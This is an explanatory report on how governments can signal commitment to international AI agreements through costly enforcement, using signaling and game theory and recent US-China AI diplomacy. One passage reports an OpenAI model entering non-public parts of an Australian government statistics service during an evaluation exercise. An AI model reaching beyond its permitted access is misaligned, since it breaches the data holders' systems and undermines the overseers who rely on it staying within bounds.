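# Government enforcement as a signal of commitment to international AI agreements

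## What enforcement can signal, and where AI agreements stand

An international agreement on artificial intelligence is a promise between governments about a technology that companies mostly build. A government can sign the agreement and then fail to apply it to its own companies, because it lacks the means or never intended to, and the other signatories know this. Part of the reason, according to a policy brief on signaling in AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is that private firms lead much of the innovation and their incentives may diverge from those of their home state. Rivals therefore learn little from a signature. They may learn more from what the government does when a company breaks the rule, particularly if acting against the company hurts the government too.

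Economists and international relations scholars study such acts in signaling theory. The theory is about people who know something about themselves and want to convince others who have good reason to doubt them. Its main terms look like ordinary English but have narrower meanings.

Enforcement is anything a government does to apply a rule to someone who has broken it, such as investigating, fining, revoking a license, prosecuting, or sanctioning a foreign company. Enforcement is demonstrative when the government intends it to inform observers as well as punish the violator. A government has commitment to an agreement if it would keep to the agreement even when it would benefit from breaking it. Outsiders cannot observe commitment directly, so they have to infer it from behavior. Theorists call a hidden characteristic like this the government's type. Credibility is the result of that inference,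 the degree to which others expect the government to keep its promise. A committed government may have little credibility, perhaps because it took office last month, and an uncommitted one may have a lot until keeping the agreement first becomes difficult. A costly signal is an act that reveals something about a government's type because a government of another type would lose too much by doing it.

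Suppose two landlords with adjoining buildings agree to stop loud parties after ten o'clock. Each wants the other to keep the agreement but loses money by keeping it himself, because the tenants who throw parties pay the highest rent. If one landlord then evicts his noisiest and most profitable tenant, his neighbor has some evidence that he is committed, since a landlord who planned to ignore the agreement would probably have kept the rent. The neighbor would learn almost nothing from the eviction of a tenant who was already months behind, because any landlord would do that. Even a ruinously expensive act is uninformative if both kinds of landlord would do it. In signaling theory, the act must be worth doing for a landlord who intends to keep the agreement, but not for one who doesn't.

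CSET defines costly signals more narrowly, as statements or actions that expose the sender to political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down. That definition fits only some of the four mechanisms in the same brief, since a sunk cost, for example, is lost whether or not the sender backs down. The definition above covers all four, which differ in when the government incurs the cost. The last column of the table applies each mechanism to enforcement.

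| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example from CSET | Counterpart in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models | A public promise to prosecute the next violation, whoever commits it |
| Sunk cost | Now, with no way to recover it | Licensing and registration requirements, or test facilities | An order that takes a leading domestic company's product off the market |
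| Installment cost | In the future, whatever happens | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers | The yearly budget of a standing inspectorate |
| Reducible cost | Now, with an offset later if it keeps its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily | A certification office whose certificates later win domestic firms access to foreign markets |

Real cases mix these. A government that shuts down a product loses the revenue for good. If it announces the shutdown as a precedent, it also ties its hands for the next case.

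### Restraint and resolve

A government can enforce rules against its own firms, foreign firms or other states, and what outsiders can infer from this depends heavily on the target.

A government that orders its leading AI company to withdraw a model gives up tax revenue, goodwill in the industry, and perhaps some of its lead over a rival. Other governments can take this as evidence of restraint, the willingness to limit oneself even when it is against one's interests. Fining a foreign company under domestic law (extraterritorial enforcement) or imposing sanctions on another state is mainly evidence of resolve, the willingness to accept losses to punish or coerce others. These actions don't show whether a government would restrain its own companies, because a government that wanted limits only on others would take them too.

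An agreement needs governments to show both restraint and resolve. Suppose two governments agree to cap the computing power companies may use to train a model. Each has to judge whether the other will hold its own developers to the cap, because otherwise complying means falling behind for no benefit. Each also has to judge how the other would respond to a breach, because if the response would be minor, cheating carries little risk. A government with a reputation for restraint but not resolve invites others to cheat. If it shows resolve but no visible restraint, rivals will reasonably suspect that it wants the agreement mainly to hold them back.

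The defendant's nationality is only a rough guide to what an enforcement action signals, so it helps to consider who loses and who gains from the case. When American prosecutors charge an American with smuggling AI chips to China, the defendant is domestic, but the rule exists to keep hardware from a rival, so an official in Beijing will see resolve in the case and little restraint. A government may also punish a domestic company to settle a political score or help a favored competitor, in which case the punishment is weak evidence of anything to do with the agreement. A case against a foreign firm can support a claim of restraint if the government has just applied the same rule at home.

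### What enforcement does besides signaling

If a government fines a company for breaking an AI rule and a rival government tightens its own rules some months later, the fine may have persuaded the rival, but the same sequence can have other causes.

Enforcement can change behavior without changing anyone's view of the government's commitment. A fine can deter other companies from breaking the rule, and a rival government may then adjust its policy in response to the change in the industry. A fine can also change what the rival stands to gain or lose. If it slows a leading developer, the rival is under less pressure to race and can adopt stricter rules. Enforcement can also show that investigators are able to detect violations. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by breaking a rule, the fine is $30 million, and the company puts its chance of being caught at one in five. The expected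 fine is $6 million, so the violation pays. If a published case convinces the company that the chance is closer to one in two, the expected fine rises to about $15 million and the violation no longer pays, even though the company's opinion of the government's commitment is unchanged.

Two hypothetical cases help separate these effects. If the government seized smuggled chips in secret, the buyer would still go without them, so that part of the effect works through payoffs and not through signaling, which requires an audience. Similarly, if everyone already knew how committed the government was, any effect that remained would not be signaling.

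Deterrence is hard to separate from signaling resolve because it also works through beliefs. A smuggler who quits after someone else's conviction has concluded that this government prosecutes smugglers, which is a belief about its resolve. Outcomes alone will therefore rarely distinguish signaling resolve from deterring violators. Signaling restraint is easier to distinguish from deterrence. A foreign government that watches Washington fine an American developer does not risk being fined itself, so simple deterrence cannot explain a change in its estimate of Washington.

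### International AI agreements as of December 2026

The AI agreement with the most legal substance is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. States that join must adopt measures to give effect to its principles, set up or designate a body to oversee compliance at home, and report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. The convention doesn't provide for international inspections or penalties. Parties that disagree about its application are to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means.

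The convention also covers little of what matters most to military rivals. It excludes national defense, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. For private companies not acting on behalf of public authorities, each party may either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". The United States signed the convention in 2024, but China took no part in the negotiations.

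The main arrangement between the United States and China dates from September 2026 and followed a month of open suspicion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for stricter regulation of the most advanced systems and argued that it would need cooperation between the two countries. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a conspiracy to give China the advantage, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings a tactic to give the United States the advantage.

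On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out American export controls on chips, which require a license to sell them abroad. President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. As the visit ended, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as closing without a formal AI agreement. The lists of outcomes that the two governments then published do not read like a treaty either.

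The official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI in its seventh item. The two sides establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The item includes no penalties or inspections, and does not require either government to regulate its own companies.

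The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit describes the dialogue in nearly the same words as the Chinese text, but replaces AI with "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text kept the old one. Zhao Chaoyi (2026) reported the Foreign Ministry's response for the state broadcaster CCTV in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Answers a Question on Artificial Intelligence*. When a reporter asked about the difference, the ministry replied that China respects the American wording.

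A more serious gap is that the fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what notice each side would give the other. This had not changed by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists the open points: who staffs the channel, which events governments must report, and what either should do after an alert. The same article mentions an event that the channel might be expected to cover. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The published terms do not settle whether Washington would have to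 tell Beijing about a similar case.

Supporters compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which CSET also cites as having benefited the United States after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline lets governments send messages quickly but does not make the messages believable. The AI channel could still carry a credible signal of commitment in one situation, if a government reported an embarrassing failure at one of its own laboratories that the other side would never have discovered. The report would damage its reputation, which a less committed government would avoid. But neither government has accepted a duty to report, so staying silent is not a breach.

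American officials have been explicit about the limits of dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

Expectations for November were higher. Bessent said in a November 10 speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the plans did not include this, EconoTimes noted, and a week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for the technology but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US,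 China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. The readout does not mention guardrails, testing practices or a session of the dialogue. On the public record, the November exchange produced only the phrase "minimum guardrails", with no penalty, inspection or domestic duty attached.

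On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the claim rests on one official's description in a television interview. The Chinese readout includes the general language about human control but no reference to military decisions. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding has no known penalty, inspection or domestic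 duty, and compliance would be hard to observe from outside because a strike approved by a human looks much like one that wasn't.

Beijing probably learned more from two other American acts that week than from the guardrails. On November 16, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. On November 19, the day Trump announced the guardrails, he also said that he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. Chinese officials therefore had new evidence of American resolve that week, and some evidence against American restraint. CSET calls sending several signals at once "multivalent signaling" and warns that the signals can contradict one another.

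Even the chip restriction is an ambiguous signal, because it directly changes China's payoffs by reducing the computing power that Chinese companies can get, whatever Beijing believes about American intentions. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy under license, as it tries to build its own supply. If China later accepts or refuses limits on AI, the reason may be the scarcity of chips as much as any judgment about American intentions. The arrangements between the two countries contain no rule that a company could break, so a government that wants to demonstrate commitment through enforcement has to enforce its own law, which at present means export controls and domestic AI statutes.

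## When a costly enforcement act reveals a committed government

Suppose an AI company breaks a safety rule, and its home government must decide whether to take the company's best model off the market. Other governments don't know whether this one is committed to the agreement behind the rule. How much they can learn from seeing it withdraw the model depends on four quantities.

The government loses c from the shutdown, through lower tax revenue, anger from the industry and a weaker position against foreign developers. If other governments come to believe it is committed, they keep their side of the agreement, which is worth R to the government that ordered the shutdown. That government may also value removing a dangerous product for its own sake. Removal is worth vC to a committed government and a smaller amount, vU, to an uncommitted one.

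Assume that the other governments will treat a shutdown as proof of commitment and inaction as proof of the opposite. A committed government then gains vC + R − c by enforcing, so it enforces if c is less than vC + R. An uncommitted government would gain vU + R − c, so it does nothing if c is greater than vU + R. The observers are right to treat the shutdown as proof only if both conditions hold:

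vU + R < c < vC + R

Suppose R = 4, vC = 5 and vU = 1, in any unit. Only a committed government will order the shutdown if it costs between 5 and 9. At a cost of 7, for example, a committed government would gain 2 overall and an uncommitted one would lose 2. At a cost of 10, neither would order it, so observers couldn't tell them apart. At a cost of 0.5, even an uncommitted government would order the shutdown for its own sake, so ordering it wouldn't reveal commitment.

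The width of the range is vC − vU, so a larger R moves the range upward without widening it. If being believed were worth 10 instead of 4, the shutdown would have to cost between 11 and 15, because a more valuable agreement gives an uncommitted government more reason to fake commitment. In the original example, the committed government also loses on the enforcement itself, which costs 7 but is worth only 5 to it. It acts because others are watching, and it would let the same violation pass if nobody could see the case.

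If the offending company is foreign and has a domestic competitor, an uncommitted government may have a reason to order the shutdown that is unrelated to the agreement, which is to protect the competitor. If this raises vU from 1 to 4.5, the range shrinks to between 8.5 and 9. The shutdown that cost 7 and used to be convincing now leaves an uncommitted government 1.5 ahead. A government could still find an act that costs 8.7, but no foreign observer can estimate the cost of a regulatory decision that finely. A committed government may want to protect the competitor too, in which case vC also rises and the whole range moves up. In both cases, the shutdown's cost of 7 is below the range, so it is uninformative.

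### Partial evidence

Observers rarely know these values, and governments of the same kind differ from one another, so in practice an enforcement act raises or lowers the probability that a government is committed. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

How strongly enforcement signals commitment depends on how likely uncommitted governments are to enforce too. For example, observers might believe that 30 of 100 governments are committed. If 80% of the committed governments and 20% of the uncommitted ones would enforce in a given situation, 24 committed and 14 uncommitted governments would do so. An observer who sees a government enforce should then raise the estimated probability that it is committed from 30% to 63% (24 of 38). If the committed governments behave the same way but 70% of the uncommitted ones would also enforce, perhaps because they all have an industry to protect, 49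 uncommitted governments would do so, and the estimate should rise only to 33% (24 of 73).

Once a violation is public, a government reveals something about its commitment whether it enforces the agreement or not. In the first case, 6 of the 62 governments that let the violation pass are committed, so inaction lowers the estimated chance that a government is committed from 30% to about 10%.

A shutdown whose cost is just outside the separating range still gives good, though partial, evidence of this kind. If the shutdown cost in the original example is 4.5, a little below the minimum of 5, and the benefit of being believed grows in proportion to the belief, some uncommitted governments will imitate the committed ones. They will do so until observers' belief that a government that shuts down is committed falls to 87.5%. At that point imitation no longer brings a net gain, since 1 + 0.875 ×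 4 = 4.5. With the same 30% starting estimate, belief falls that far when only about 6% of uncommitted governments imitate.

### From job applicants to heads of government

The condition comes from a model of hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Education level y costs the less productive applicants y, in money and effort, and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level y* and 1 to everyone else.

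A less productive applicant will skip the education if 1 is more than 2 − y*, that is, if y* is above 1. A more productive one will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, that is, if y* is below 2. Any level between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants correctly, even though education in the model doesn't make anyone more productive. The critical assumption, as Spence called it, is that signaling costs fall as productivity rises. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice. The shutdown example satisfies the assumption in a slightly different way. Both kinds of government bear the same cost c, but the committed kind gets more of it back in things it values.

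The model has infinitely many equilibria. A required level of 1.1 sorts applicants as well as a level of 1.9 does, and employers' expectations determine which one prevails. The higher level costs productive applicants more but gives employers no extra information. Whether an enforcement act convinces a government's rivals also depends on what they expect. A shutdown that costs 6 falls inside the separating range, but it will not convince rivals who treat only acts that cost 8 or more as proof. This is a practical difficulty for AI agreements because governments have had little chance to form shared expectations about what convincing enforcement looks like.

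Spence borrowed some of his vocabulary from Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations. Signals are characteristics that people can change, such as education, and indices are those they can't. Spence also thanked the economist Thomas Schelling, who had worked on a related problem. After 1945 the United States had to convince others that it would go to war for distant allies. Schelling proposed in the 1950s that states could make such commitments credible by tying their own hands (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

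Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, combined the two ideas in a game between states. A leader who wants to show that a threat is serious can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for abandoning (an "audience cost"). In the game's equilibria, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Tying hands is attractive because a leader who intends to keep the commitment never incurs the audience cost. Fearon acknowledged that leaders do sometimes bluff in real crises, and that it is unclear why the logic that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't rule it out there.

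### Four kinds of cost in enforcement

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the cost comes and in whether the cost depends on later behavior. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that these two properties, with two possible values each, make four combinations, and added the missing two. The table gives an example of enforcement for each combination.

| | Cost is the same whatever the government does later | Cost depends on whether the government keeps its word |
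|---|---|---|
| **Cost comes now** | Sunk: a fine on a national champion | Reducible: compliance infrastructure that pays off only under an agreement |
| **Cost comes later** | Installment: a funded inspectorate | Tied hands: automatic statutory penalties |

When a government fines a national champion, a domestic company that it favors, it collects the fine but loses the investment the company no longer makes and the political support the company withdraws. A fine on a foreign company can leave the government richer, with few of those losses.

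If a statute sets an automatic penalty, such as requiring the regulator to suspend a model after a serious violation, a minister who wants to spare a favored company has to change the law or defy it, and both are hard to do quietly. A committed government expects to lose little from such a law, though it does give up the flexibility to waive the penalty when the violation turns out to be harmless or the evidence is ambiguous.

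Quek argues that observers may discount an installment cost, such as an inspectorate's budget, because people give less weight to later costs and because the government might never pay. He illustrates installment costs with American nuclear weapons on foreign soil, which by his estimate cost about $260 million a year to maintain at a single NATO base. Some such costs are practically irrevocable, because dismantling the base would cost more than keeping it. An inspectorate is easier to dismantle, since a legislature can defund it in the next budget. Quek's remedy is to add a second signal that ties the government's hands, and here a funding guarantee written into law might serve.

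One example of compliance infrastructure is a national registry of large AI training runs, built to a standard that foreign inspectors accept. Suppose it costs 6 to build and returns 8 if the agreement survives, because foreign markets then admit products that it has certified. A government that intends to comply expects to gain 2, while one that plans to cheat, and expects the agreement to collapse when others find out, expects to lose 6. Building the registry therefore signals that a government intends to comply. The signal fails if the registry is useful without the agreement, for instance because the government wants to monitor its companies anyway.

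Quek's examples of reducible costs come from military crises. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantánamo. The evacuation did little to improve the chance of winning a war, but it reduced what the United States would lose by fighting one. Soviet military intelligence then reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and this was among the reports that reached Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a settlement. In Quek's survey experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that added credibility even when they were small.

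Small signals of the other kinds may even do harm. Fearon conjectured that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve, because a resolved state would have sent a larger one. Observers might likewise doubt a government's resolve if its regulator imposes only a token fine on a company whose product it could have withdrawn.

The CSET brief on AI applies all four mechanisms to three cases: military AI and autonomy, "democratic AI" built around human rights and privacy, and the release of large language models by private companies. Its examples can obscure who pays. The brief lists licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs, for instance, but companies bear most of the expense. A licensing rule is therefore evidence of a government's commitment only to the extent that the government cares about its companies' losses.

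The brief is more convincing on how signals can go wrong. American statements about democratic AI may unintentionally alienate partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Companies may also think about costs differently from governments. Signaling calls for transparency, which can conflict with privacy and security. Enforcement can easily create this conflict, since the evidence that would convince a foreign government may include trade secrets or show how investigators found the violation. CSET recommends that governments include costly signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with allies and competitors. That would help with Spence's problem of multiple equilibria, because the two sides could learn in advance what each would count as proof.

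### Do governments really signal this way?

Few governments seem to spend money solely to signal their resolve. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples of sunk-cost signals in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that a state with resources to spare would rather spend them on something useful, such as improving its chance of winning a war, which they call balance tilting, or paying some of the war's costs in advance.

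Quek gave part of a reply in his earlier article, where he wrote that real signals are "usually mixed cases". Fearon himself had written that there were few pure examples. Mobilizing troops costs money, but it also improves the odds in battle and puts a leader's reputation at stake. A shutdown that sets a precedent is mixed in the same way. A useful act can still separate committed governments from uncommitted ones, as long as it isn't useful enough to make it worthwhile for an uncommitted government.

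But if the reply is right and governments prefer signals that have other uses, observers have to ask which governments would value those uses. Extra weapons are most useful to a state that expects to fight, so acquiring them is still some evidence of resolve. A system for tracking AI chips is useful to a government that wants an agreement, but also to one that wants to keep its rival short of chips. The more uses an enforcement tool has, the higher vU is likely to be.

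Noam Reich raises a more basic objection in *Dynamic Screening*. He doubts that the most resolved states want to signal at all. In his model, two states in a crisis can start a war, concede or wait, and they lose a little for as long as they wait. A state that would do well in a war has little reason to invest in a peaceful settlement, so it fights early. A state that would do badly fears being attacked before it concedes, so it concedes early. Moderately resolved states wait longest. Observers therefore learn about a state's resolve gradually, from how long it has held out, and they take heavy investment in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation. If both sides come to find conceding too embarrassing and war too unattractive, the crisis can last forever.

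By this logic, the government most willing to punish cheaters would punish them without first demonstrating its willingness. This is a reasonable worry about sanctions and other displays of resolve, but it applies less well to restraint. Reich's resolved state can go to war alone instead of signaling. A government that wants limits on AI everywhere has no such alternative, because holding back its own companies achieves little if its rivals carry on. It needs others to believe it, so it has a reason to make a sacrifice to convince them.

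In *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that drones, contractors and volunteer soldiers let the United States use force with so little sacrifice that its threats no longer show determination. If so, a fine that would be a serious sacrifice for a small economy may reveal little about a large one's commitment. Her evidence is that American threats succeeded in 55% of cases during the Cold War and 25% afterward. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, objects that there are only 19 cases and that three of the Cold War successes are doubtful. If those three are counted as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later one.

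Sechser also finds the argument odd. If the United States could really use force with little sacrifice, nobody should doubt that it would. He thinks adversaries understood American signals well. By going to such lengths to avoid casualties, the United States showed that it was sensitive to them and would not fight a long ground war. The parallel in AI would be a regulator that fines small companies every month and never touches a leading developer. Foreign governments would conclude from that record that the regulator was unwilling to confront leading developers.

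### Why restraint is harder to show than resolve

Most of this theory grew out of crises in which a state wants to look tough. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, asks why looking benign should be harder than looking tough. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to convince others that it cares enough about a disputed issue to fight for it. In reassurance, it tries to convince them that its goals are compatible with theirs. A government that sanctions a cheater is doing something close to coercive bargaining, while one that restrains its own companies is mostly trying to reassure.

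Yoder argues that a signal of either toughness or reassurance must be costly to a dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one. Honest senders who want to look tough often lose little by signaling, because they never incur the audience costs of backing down, and the weapons they buy as a signal are useful if they have to fight. Reassurance tends to be costly even for honest senders, because a state that cuts its forces to look peaceful becomes more vulnerable to everyone, including third parties. Honest senders therefore send weaker signals, which dishonest ones can match. A government that restrains its leading AI developer is in much the same position, since it may fall behind countries that never joined the agreement.

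Tying hands, the low-cost signal in Fearon's game, also works less well for promises of restraint. Voters who are hawkish toward a rival are unlikely to punish their leader for breaking a promise to that rival. Yoder cites experiments in which assurances created weaker audience costs than threats did, or none. International audiences can replace domestic ones only if the state has important allies who would dislike the broken promise and could credibly threaten to leave.

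Yoder also argues that an observer often can't tell which issue an act concerns. China's claims in the South China Sea might reflect an interest in natural resources, military position, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States cares much more about some of these than others. A state that wants to reassure others has a reason to claim whichever motive worries them least. Nazi Germany did this in the 1930s when it presented its aggression as the reunification of ethnic Germans. In bargaining, a state instead has a reason to be honest about its motives, because it wants concessions on the issues it values most.

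A government that penalizes a foreign AI developer will say it acted for safety, whether or not its motive was protectionist, so observers may mistake protectionism for commitment. Yoder compares the observer's task to solving an equation with two unknowns, what the sender wants and how much it cares about each issue. Observers may also make the opposite error and overlook real commitment. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarreled with Britain over several matters in the Western Hemisphere, and those quarrels were a poor guide to its attitude on the questions Britain cared about most. Similarly, a government with an obvious commercial motive may still be committed to an AI agreement.

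Rising states also have difficulty reassuring others. While a state is weak, it has every reason to cooperate, whatever it wants in the long run, because others could still stop its rise. In the early 2000s, American observers had trouble judging China's intentions because its cooperative behavior was equally consistent with benign and hostile ones. Yoder concludes only that reassurance is usually harder than showing resolve, not that it is impossible.

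### Future power and future governments

AI could make the problem of rising power much worse. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a United States that seems about to acquire AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way over every other country indefinitely. They think this may not be possible, but a rival that feared it might start a preventive war. The United States would then want to show that it would not use its AI to threaten the rival's survival.

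The power-shift problem is that any cost the United States accepts today may look trivial beside what it could gain later. In a model of this problem, a war would cost each side 10, and dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. The rival will attack unless it sees a convincing signal of restraint. A restrained United States would accept a cost of up to 10 to send a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive government from sending the signal would also deter a restrained one, so sunk costs can't show the rival which kind it faces. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

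The separation condition at the start of this section assumed that being believed is worth the same to both kinds of government. The power-shift problem arises when it isn't. In the shutdown example, if being believed is worth 8 to an uncommitted government, because it will exploit the others' trust, and still 4 to a committed one, the lower limit on c rises from 5 to 9. The upper limit is also 9, so the range disappears.

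A cost that depends on later behavior can still help. If breaking the promise would cost the United States more than 50, even an aggressive government would keep it, and the rival would be safe without knowing which kind of government it faced. The penalty reduces what the United States gains from cheating but doesn't reveal the government's character. Finding a large enough penalty is difficult, though, because a state with a decisive advantage may no longer care much about its reputation.

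Patell and Guest therefore find reducible costs more promising, and propose putting assets in escrow with a third party. The United States might house many AI chips in a country it has little control over, and keep using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. They acknowledge that the right amount to put in escrow is hard to set and that a dominant United States might take the chips back by force.

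The type-shift problem, their other difficulty, would remain even if the signal were perfect. A government that is committed today may not be after an election, or after power has changed its ambitions. In their model, the rival attacks if the chance of such a change, multiplied by what it would lose to an aggressive United States, exceeds what it would lose in a war. If it would lose 10 in a war and 100 under domination, a chance above 10% is enough to make it attack, however sincere the present government is. A partner in an AI agreement makes a milder version of this calculation when deciding whether to stay in.

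A shutdown is evidence mainly about the officials who ordered it. A penalty written into statute or an inspectorate with secure funding may outlast them, though a later legislature can undo either. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can renew old assurances, and continued enforcement might do the same. A new administration that brings a costly case of its own gives other governments new evidence of commitment when they have most reason to doubt earlier assurances.

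These results are bleakest when the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to abuse it. Patell and Guest think real rivals will be unsure about both. A signal then only has to make them confident enough to hold off, which may take much less than proof. If a rival would stay in an AI agreement whenever it thought the government was more likely than not to be committed, an enforcement act that raises its estimate from 30% to 63% is enough, even though more than a third of the governments that acted this way would be uncommitted.

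## How other governments should respond, according to game theory

Suppose a rival government sees Washington take a leading AI model off the market and concludes that Washington is probably committed to the agreement. Whether the rival should restrain its own developers in return depends on how much it would gain by racing ahead alone. If that gain is large enough, restraint won't be worthwhile, however much the rival trusts Washington.

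In the simplest version, two governments each choose between restraining their AI developers and racing. The table shows one government's payoffs, in arbitrary units. The other government faces the same payoffs.

| | The other government restrains | The other government races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each government does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, although both governments prefer mutual restraint. If a government thinks the other will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better only if p is above two-thirds.

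In the earlier example, one enforcement act raised the estimated chance that a government was committed from 30% to 63%. If committed governments restrain themselves and uncommitted ones race, 63% is just below the level at which the rival should restrain itself too, so it should keep racing. If 80% of the 24 committed governments that enforced once and 20% of the 14 uncommitted ones enforce again, about 19 committed and 3 uncommitted governments remain, and the estimate rises to 87%. This increase is smaller than the first, but it is enough that the rival should switch to restraint.

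This assumes the two acts are independent. A government that brought the first case for protectionist reasons will probably bring a second against the same foreign competitor, so observers learn little from the second case. A case against a different kind of company is better evidence.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could dominate the loser. Racing is then better whether the other government holds back (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust doesn't help. Even a rival that was certain of Washington's restraint would race, because it would expect to win.

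Only a change in the payoffs can make restraint worthwhile. If other states impose a penalty of more than 1 on a government that races alone, racing alone is worth less than 4 and the game becomes an assurance game again. But a penalty only slightly above 1 still requires almost complete trust. With a penalty of k, restraint is the better choice if p is above 2/(1 + k), which is 95% for a penalty of 1.1, two-thirds for a penalty of 2, and 50% for a penalty of 3. These are expected penalties, so if the rival thinks there is only a 50% chance of punishment, the actual penalty has to be twice as large.

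In an assurance game, then, enforcement helps mainly by showing restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government has to show resolve as well.

### Which game are AI powers playing?

Researchers who want an agreement on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, disagree about how much enforcement such an agreement would need. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it might need hardly any. People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that racing would be reckless. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, and the developer might lose control of a system stronger than any army. If the developer kept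 control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

If leaders understand these dangers, they prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, which makes this an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, read in the way their argument requires, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. Restraint is then the better choice whenever the other side is more than 11% likely to restrain itself. A rival that already put that likelihood at 30% would have reason to restrain itself without seeing any enforcement.

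This is why they think verification can be far from perfect. They also expect it to be feasible, since a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites can detect. They suggest that the prospect of war may be enough for enforcement.

Another of their examples shows how much still depends on trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, with results it considers equally bad. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if something reduced its estimate for China below 10%.

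In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are much less trusting, writing that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." They point out that armed forces want many of the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of secret work. They add that leaders might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

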